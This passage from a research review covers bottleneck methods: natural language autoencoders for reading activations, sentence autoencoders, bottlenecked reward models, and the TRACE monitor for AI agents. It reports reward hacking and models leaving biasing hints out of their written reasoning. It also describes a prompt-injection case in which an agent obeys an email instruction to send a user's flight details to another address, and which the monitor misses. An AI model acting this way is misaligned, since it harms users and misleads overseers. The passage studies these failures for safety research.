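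Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish a true account of an activation from a false one by turning each account into a vector and comparing it with the real activation. The true account matched better than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the false account differed from the true one in a single claim, the true account matched better only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result could be due to chance. There were only 35 such comparisons, and he treated the verbalizer's own explanation as the true account, although such explanations contain many errors. The experiment does illustrate why a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that any single sentence in an explanation is true.

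### Whether the text comes from the activation

Even a true claim from the verbalizer may not describe the activation, because the verbalizer is a complete language model and can infer the topic and fill in the rest from what it learned in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as the most worrying difference from linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which have less capacity to add information. The auditing benchmark has this weakness because its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, which had been trained on the invented documents. When given a related activation, the verbalizer could have reproduced their content from training. Its output may still be useful to an auditor, but it would be wrong as an interpretation of the activation.

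The verbalizer can also fail by reconstructing the text around the activation and reporting that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to methods that read activations in natural language. In Anthropic's setup, the explanations are too short to copy a whole training context, but they sometimes quote from it.

Researchers can partly test whether a verbalizer does more than copy the text by training a model to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes twelve such models, each examined with a verbalizer trained on the original version. The explanations included the secret word at 14–27% of positions. The verbalizer can't have copied the word, since it isn't in the text, but it might guess it from the hints.

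In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between the altered and original models' activations. This recovered the word for most of the models. Subtraction should remove much of what the two models share, including the text itself, so this is somewhat better evidence that the word comes from the altered activation.

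The evidence that these methods work is weakest when they are used to explain why a model acted as it did. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong answer. They removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the model's mistake, then tested whether the explanations could reveal that cause. Performance did not improve after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. One activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

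A model's written reasoning can affect its answer. Later tokens depend on it, so changing a step can change the conclusion, whereas deleting a verbalizer's explanation has no effect on the target model. But the answer doesn't depend only on the written reasoning, since attention also reaches the prompt and the internal vectors at every earlier position. Huang and colleagues cite studies by Turpin, Chen and others in which models received hints or biasing cues and often didn't mention them in their reasoning. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that both kinds of text have the same problem, because people treat words that training has paired with a process as a report on that process. Researchers can at least test written reasoning directly by editing it and letting the model continue.

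### How much a model can put into words

Some of what a model represents may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model might be unable to describe the trigger even where other methods can detect it. The 20–40% of variance missing from their reconstructions doesn't measure how much can't be put into words, because the length limit and the reconstructor's errors also contribute to the loss.

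Alternatively, a model may already keep what it can verbalize in a limited part of its activations. Reading that part would mean finding an existing bottleneck rather than imposing one. The Oracle Lens, a tool from Gurnee and colleagues described in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), could help investigate this. An oracle model writes short phrases for an activation, and the full system can map the phrases back to directions and rebuild the activation from them. By construction, phrases can express whatever part of the activation is rebuilt. Removing those directions would test whether the model relies on them, and whether it can still do tasks that don't require it to report anything.

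Any such part probably changes from layer to layer. Bazzani and Mossing trained a verbalizer on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and then gave it activations from other layers. For six secret words, it named the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24.

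## When bottlenecks help in tasks other than retrieval

Search with one vector per passage suits bottlenecks unusually well, because the engine has to encode its passages before anyone types a query. Storing a vector of 768 16-bit numbers for each of the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO takes about 13.5 gigabytes. The engine can't reread all the passages for every query, so it can't use anything the encoder left out. Training that makes a decoder depend on the vector therefore puts the encoder under much the same limit as search does. Even so, the bottleneck itself improved search scores by only about one point.

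Most other tasks have no such limit. A program that sorts emails into folders can read every word of an email, and a language model that answers a question can attend to the whole document. A bottleneck then takes away information that the task would have allowed, so it has to bring some benefit in return. Four conditions make that more likely:

- The later task reads only the summary.
- The training target requires the same information as the task.
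- The detail that the encoder discards is irrelevant or misleading.
- The summary's capacity is close to what the task requires.

### A summary with the topic but not the date

Suppose an archive holds news reports on four equally common topics. Each report gives the date of an event, which can fall on any of the 3,652 days of one decade, whatever the topic. Naming the topic takes 2 bits and naming the date takes log₂ 3,652 ≈ 11.8 bits.

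An encoder trained to help a classifier identify the topic, with a light penalty on the rate, should settle on a two-bit code, such as 00 for politics and 01 for sport. The classifier is then always right. But the code carries no information about the date, so even the largest decoder can only guess it, and a guess is right once in 3,652 tries. The code is also about as legible as a code can be, with four states and a correct name for each, but this legibility doesn't indicate that the code will fail on dates.

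Extra capacity doesn't help by itself. A 20-bit code could also hold the date, but training doesn't push the encoder to include it, because doing so wouldn't lower the classifier's loss.

A reconstruction target does reward it, though less than one might expect. Suppose a decoder restores 100 hidden words separately, each from very little context. Knowing the topic might save 0.2 bits of surprise on each word, or 20 bits in total, for 2 bits of capacity. Knowing the date saves 11.8 bits for 11.8 bits of capacity. Per bit, the topic is worth ten times as much, so an encoder that is short of room should drop the date first. Names, figures and quotations have the same disadvantage, because they help to predict little apart from themselves. (With a perfect left-to-right decoder the difference disappears. It can infer the topic from the opening words, so the topic saves only 2 bits over the whole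 text.)

### Sentence similarity and classification

Sentence similarity is the task closest to retrieval, because a program scores two sentences by comparing one vector for each. In *Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models*, Montero, Pappas and Smith (2021) built an autoencoder for this and other sentence tasks. They froze RoBERTa and trained an attention step that pools its outputs into one vector, with the [CLS] vector as the query. A one-layer decoder then reconstructs the sentence from the pooled vector. Ordinary attention doesn't work well in this decoder because, with only one vector to attend to, the attention weight is always 1 and every position receives the same information. They therefore added a gate that controls how much of each component of the vector each position uses.

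The test scores are rank correlations, multiplied by 100, between the vectors' similarity and people's ratings. Without any labelled pairs, the autoencoder scored 58.5. Averaging BERT's output vectors scored only 46.4, but averaging GloVe vectors, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 58.0. After fine-tuning on labelled sentence pairs, the autoencoder scored 78.6, compared with 76.9 for RoBERTa with simpler pooling.

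That gain of 1.7 points may not come from the bottleneck. In a separate comparison of pooling methods, the attention step scored 81.9 and a plain average 80.8. Montero and colleagues suspect that the attention step did better because it can give some tokens more weight than others. A model could weight tokens this way without being trained to reconstruct sentences.

On GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests, the autoencoder raised RoBERTa's score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical from 63.6 to 66.0. The sentiment classification score barely changed, from 94.8 to 95.0. The average over the other tasks, most of which involve two sentences, stayed at 88.7. The grammar task may have gained most because the autoencoder must preserve a sentence's exact grammatical form to restore it word for word.

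These scores measure performance, but one experiment also tested legibility in the sense of "used". The researchers calculated a sentiment direction from 100 negative and 100 positive sentences, added multiples of it to the vectors of restaurant and shop reviews, and decoded the results. A separate classifier checked whether the sentiment had changed. The method worked about as well as an older autoencoder trained on such reviews, and better once the newer model had also trained on them a little. The decoder therefore uses that direction. Stronger edits generally preserve less of the original wording.

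### What CrossBERT gains from a separate predictor

CrossBERT, a newer text encoder, improves performance on classification and similarity tasks without compressing each text into a single vector. Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026) adapted the masked autoencoder for images to text in *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*. The encoder processes only the visible half of a text's tokens. A separate six-layer predictor fills in the hidden tokens by attending to the encoder's outputs, and the hidden positions can't attend to one another. Each text appears in two versions with opposite halves hidden, so the model learns from every token.

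The researchers trained BERT, CrossBERT and ELECTRA with the same encoder design on 50 billion tokens each. ELECTRA is trained to predict, at each position, whether a small model has replaced the original token. The researchers tested all three on GLUE and on MTEB, a benchmark that covers classification, clustering, similarity and search.

| Test | BERT | CrossBERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, linear probe on the frozen encoder | 67.4 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
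| GLUE, fine-tuned | 86.4 | 86.6 | 87.8 |
| MTEB, frozen encoder with a trained pooler | 42.1 | 53.6 | 22.4 |
| MTEB, fine-tuned | 53.9 | 54.1 | 49.0 |

The first row measures legibility in the sense of "recoverable", because the probe is linear and takes a plain average of the encoder's outputs as input. The other rows measure performance. CrossBERT's advantage over BERT nearly disappears with fine-tuning, so its training seems mainly to have made the information easier for a simple model to extract.

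The predictor can attend to every vector the encoder produces, so this gain doesn't come from a bottleneck. For a 100-token text with half the tokens hidden, that is 50 vectors of 768 numbers, or about 614,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The 50 visible tokens need only about 780 bits. When Dervishi and colleagues made the predictor much narrower, with 192 numbers per position, the probe's score fell to 71.2. The largest predictor they tried scored highest, at 74.2.

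The separation of encoder and predictor explains the results better. BERT's last layers have to both produce a general representation and predict the masked words. A probe three layers before the end of BERT scored 70.2, which closes 2.8 points of the 6.4-point gap between BERT and CrossBERT. The masking rate doesn't explain the rest, because CrossBERT still scored 73.8 when it masked only 20% of tokens, the same rate as BERT. Similarly, in the image experiments, a deeper decoder made the encoder's output easier for a linear probe to read.

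The frozen MTEB comparison slightly favours CrossBERT, because its pooler starts from the trained predictor and BERT's starts from scratch. On a later version of the benchmark, CrossBERT scored 56.7 with this initialisation and 53.7 without it. BERT scored 45.9, so most of the difference remains.

Dervishi and colleagues also argue that BERT's frozen representations get worse as the model grows. At about a billion parameters, BERT scored 63.0 with the linear probe and CrossBERT scored 81.0. Some of that gap may come from failed training, because the large BERT models had sudden spikes in their loss. New training settings raised an ELECTRA model of similar size from 66.5 to 80.4 but raised BERT only to 64.6, though a BERT twice the size reached 72.2.

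ELECTRA's results show how much the training target matters. Spotting replaced tokens requires detailed information about each position, and ELECTRA scored highest of the three models with a linear probe on GLUE. But with its encoder frozen, it scored 0.0 on MTEB's search tasks. Its training target didn't require it to arrange whole texts by meaning. A representation that works well for one reader on one set of tasks can therefore be almost useless for another.

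### Misleading detail and shifted data

A bottleneck should make a model more robust if it removes details that mislead the model on new data. Alemi and colleagues' variational bottleneck helped their networks resist inputs designed to fool them. But the objective defines relevance by the training data, so it can't identify a pattern that holds in training but fails on new data.

Suppose a model has to tell two kinds of animal apart. In the training photographs, the animal's shape indicates the right answer 90% of the time and the background 95% of the time, with independent errors. The shape carries 0.531 bits about the answer and the background carries 0.714 bits. An encoder that can send only one of these features sends the background. If the animals appear on backgrounds unrelated to their kind, the model is right 50% of the time, and no new decoder can improve on that.

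A model that keeps both features also does badly at first, because it relies on the background whenever the two disagree. But its representation still contains the shape, so a new classifier trained on a few labelled photographs from the new setting could get back to 90%. The bottleneck makes that recovery impossible here because it removes the shape.

A bottleneck is more likely to help when the unwanted detail is noise specific to the training examples, because a model with a limited rate has less room to memorize it. Better results on unfamiliar data don't prove that compression caused them, since networks can also do well without it. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) also cites evidence that too much compression can make features less transferable.

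### Reward models

Reward models provide a practical test of a variational bottleneck under changing data. A reward model learns to score answers from pairs in which people have marked the better one, and a language model then trains to get high scores. This often leads to reward hacking, in which the language model finds answers that score well without being good, for example because they are long. The language model's training causes the change in data, because it moves the answers away from those the reward model learned from.

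*InfoRM* (2024) describes a reward model with a noisy code between the language model that reads the answer and the small network that calculates the score. The loss penalizes the information that the code carries about the text. The score depends only on the code, so this design meets the condition that the later task uses only the summary.

The experiments simulated the process with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In one test, the reward model under study had 1.4 billion parameters, and 25% of its training labels were noisy. Training against an ordinary reward model led to hacking. A penalty for moving away from the original language model reduced the problem, but the bottleneck gave more stable training and better final answers. The bottleneck also helped without the label noise, and it helped more than making the reward model larger. These results measure only performance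 as judged by another model.

A later paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), measures how far each answer's code lies from the codes of answers written before reward training. It uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much those earlier codes vary in each direction. If they typically vary by 1 unit in one direction and 3 in another, a 3-unit shift counts as 3 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

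Answers that GPT-4 had classified as reward hacking formed a separate group with much larger distances. This is some evidence of legibility, because a simple calculation on the code can identify suspicious answers. But the distance doesn't show what is wrong with an answer, and an unusual but good answer might also be far from the others.

In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla examined what such a bottleneck removes. They trained reward models on safety preferences with different penalties, then fitted sparse autoencoders to the representations just before and just after the bottleneck. Features they classed as spurious disappeared, but features relevant to safety also weakened. On RewardBench, which tests reward models on several kinds of request, an ordinary reward model scored higher on average than the best version with a bottleneck.

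The two lines of work don't necessarily conflict. *InfoRM* tests whether a reward model holds up when a language model is optimized against it, while RewardBench tests reward models on a fixed set of answers. Training on safety preferences also does little to make the encoder keep details that are irrelevant to those preferences but may be essential for judging other kinds of answers, such as mathematical ones.

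Liu and Shukla's study is one of the few to examine named features on both sides of a bottleneck. When a feature disappears from the second autoencoder, the bottleneck may have removed the information, or it may have mixed it with other information so that it no longer forms a separate feature. Probing for the same property before and after the bottleneck would help to distinguish the two cases.

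### Reasoning with a rewritten memory

Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bottlenecked Transformers* that compression could help language models reason. A model stores keys and values for earlier tokens in its KV cache, which lets it look up almost any detail of the preceding text. The researchers think that much of this detail is unnecessary for the next step and makes it harder for the model to apply general rules.

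The remedy is a second, smaller transformer. Whenever the model finishes a line of reasoning, this transformer rewrites the cache entries for the latest step and the earlier entries that received the most attention during that step. The model then continues from the revised cache.

The rewritten entries have the same size as the old ones, and the model keeps all of them. The processor may discard information, but nothing forces it to. Oomerjee and colleagues use the data processing inequality to claim that rewriting reduces the information about the input, but a reversible rewrite would preserve all of it. A Bottlenecked Transformer has no new bottleneck in the sense used for the other systems here.

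An early version of the work used very small models on multiplication, polynomials and Sudoku. The ordinary transformers had 4, 8 or 16 million parameters. The new design combined a 4-million-parameter model with a processor of 0.7 to 2.8 million parameters.

| Task | Rewritten cache compared with the best ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Multiplication | Much better, and almost perfect on problems as hard as those in training |
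| Polynomials | Up to twice the accuracy |
| Sudoku | About equal |

The new design also did better on multiplication and polynomial problems harder than those in training, and larger processors helped more. The ordinary models made almost no progress on these problems, and some got worse as they grew.

Some baseline models saved memory by deleting cache entries, which reduced their capacity. Their accuracy fell sharply on examples where they deleted any entries. Most Sudoku problems were longer than 128 tokens, and models limited to 128 entries failed completely. The researchers conclude that such tasks need unrestricted memory. In this experiment, only the design that kept its capacity succeeded.

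As evidence of compression, Oomerjee and colleagues measured how unevenly the model spreads its attention:

$$F = \log(\text{number of entries}) - H(\text{attention}).$$

With eight entries, F is 0 bits if attention is spread evenly and 3 bits if it all goes to one entry. During training on multiplication, average F rose in ordinary models and fell in the new ones, while the new models became more accurate. The researchers derive F as a lower bound on the information in the cache, but this bound can fall without the information decreasing. F describes how the model reads the cache and is weak evidence about what the cache contains.

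The current version adds a processor to pretrained language models and tests them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Models with the processor did better than the unmodified models and than models with pause tokens, which add computation without rewriting the cache. The largest gain was 6.6 percentage points, on selected combinations of model and task. The comparison with pause tokens makes it less likely that extra computation alone explains the gains. None of these experiments tested whether the rewritten cache was easier to read.

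### How much capacity is enough

If a summary works best when its capacity matches the task, performance should peak at an intermediate size. Too little capacity eventually leads to the collapse seen in variational models, and too much would let the summary keep irrelevant detail. Experiments often find a peak, but not always at the size the theory predicts.

Rajpal and Goodman studied the question in systems whose true state they knew. Each system has a state of three numbers. One example is the Lorenz attractor, a standard model of chaotic motion. They used a random projection to turn this state into ten noisy numbers at each time step. A network had to predict the next values, including for new projections and for systems absent from training. It consisted of a fixed, random recurrent network, followed by a trained bottleneck layer and then a linear readout.

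Although three numbers describe the state, prediction errors kept falling until the bottleneck was ten numbers wide, the same width as the input, and rose slightly beyond that. The learned representation also matched the true state best at width ten. Activity in the wide layer still varied mainly along three dimensions, so the network found a compact description without a narrow layer to force it.

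This experiment did measure legibility. The researchers reduced the layer's activity to its three main directions and compared them with the true state using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the best linear match between two sets of variables. A good match means that a linear function can recover the true state from these directions, but any one direction may still mix several of the state's components.

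A network without the bottleneck layer learned the training data but failed on new projections and new systems. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck was necessary. However, the layer was also the only part that backpropagation trained. Without it, the model had a fixed random network and a linear readout, so the result may show that learning a representation helps, whatever its width.

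In work on monitoring AI agents, performance peaked at an intermediate number of summary vectors. An agent may take dozens of steps, none of which looks dangerous alone. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to compress the record of these steps into 16 vectors. A second model reads the vectors together with the complete record and judges whether the agent's behaviour was safe.

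Hong and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 vectors with three models on three benchmarks. Accuracy was usually highest at around 16 vectors and lower with very few. Exceptions included Qwen3-8B on one benchmark, where accuracy dipped at 32 vectors and peaked at 64. They suggest that a small set of vectors loses scattered evidence, while a large one picks up shortcuts and noise.

Nominal capacity can't explain the poor results with few vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, two vectors can hold 131,072 bits, and the verdict is a single bit. More vectors may make it easier to learn how to gather the evidence. Using 16 tokens is not a general rule, since the best number in other systems was four for multimodal search and one for robot control.

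TRACE did better overall than ordinary fine-tuning. With Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on one benchmark was 91.6%, compared with 80.2% for fine-tuning, but it led by only one or two points on the other two. Fine-tuning did better on some additional tests, such as the R-Judge benchmark with the older Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 90.8% and TRACE scored 80.5%. TRACE also did better when trained on one benchmark and tested on another. It trains about 8 million parameters in the 8-billion-parameter models, whereas fine-tuning changes all of them, and training fewer parameters could itself reduce overfitting.

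Removing the summary cut accuracy on R-Judge from 93.4% to 47.9%, about what guessing would give. This is weaker evidence for compression than the size of the drop suggests, because nearly all the trainable parameters belong to the compressor. Without it, only a linear classifier on a frozen model could learn the task. The experiment shows that the trained part was necessary but leaves open whether it had to be a small summary. Hong and colleagues tested performance and acknowledge that people can't read the 16 vectors, which makes the system harder to audit.

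### Copying, rare details and unforeseen questions

Exact copying is an obvious weakness of short summaries, because no token can be dropped or replaced. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* tested three models that encode a text in one vector on a few paragraphs. SONAR, Meta's translation model, did best and reproduced most of the wording, but it swapped the two languages where the original mentioned encoding French and decoding English.

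The other models changed figures and names. A model based on T5, an older language model, turned the sizes 1024 and 1536 into 1025 and 536, and renamed one of the models "TomatoBox". The third, the method of Morris and colleagues without its correction steps, gave one of the sizes as 1532. These are single informal examples of performance and do not test legibility, but they show that a fluent reconstruction can be wrong in details that a reader has no reason to doubt.

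Such errors may occur because the encoder's training favours meaning over wording. Kuratov and colleagues' crammed vectors show that the errors don't mean the vector was too small. A commenter on the review notes that SONAR's developers gave exact reconstruction a low weight because it hurt translation, and attributes the harm to details of one language's wording taking up space in the vector. A training target that preserves those details would suit copying but harm a task that needs only the meaning.

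Rare details matter in agent monitoring too. In one case, a user asked an agent to read an email that contained an instruction to send the user's flight details to another address, and the agent followed it. TRACE classified this as safe. The decisive evidence was one sentence in an otherwise ordinary record. Compression can't fully explain the error, because the second model also had the complete record and an ordinary fine-tuned model made the same mistake.

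Questions that nobody foresaw are a more basic problem. Suppose a report contains 50 unrelated facts, each with 10 bits of uncertainty, and someone will later ask about one of them at random. An encoder that is given the question in advance needs only 10 bits to answer it, but without the question it needs 500 bits to cover all 50 facts. With 100 bits it can store ten facts in full, which is enough to answer the question only 20% of the time.

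This may be why Transluce's concept decoder, whose encoder never sees the question, did better on one jailbreak without its bottleneck.

Keeping the original text avoids the loss, which is why Hong and colleagues let their second model read the complete record. But this takes more memory. In their tests, TRACE used 31.9 gigabytes at its peak, compared with 15.4 for the fine-tuned model. Keeping the text also weakens any argument from legibility, because a person who could read the summary still wouldn't know what else the second model had taken from the record.
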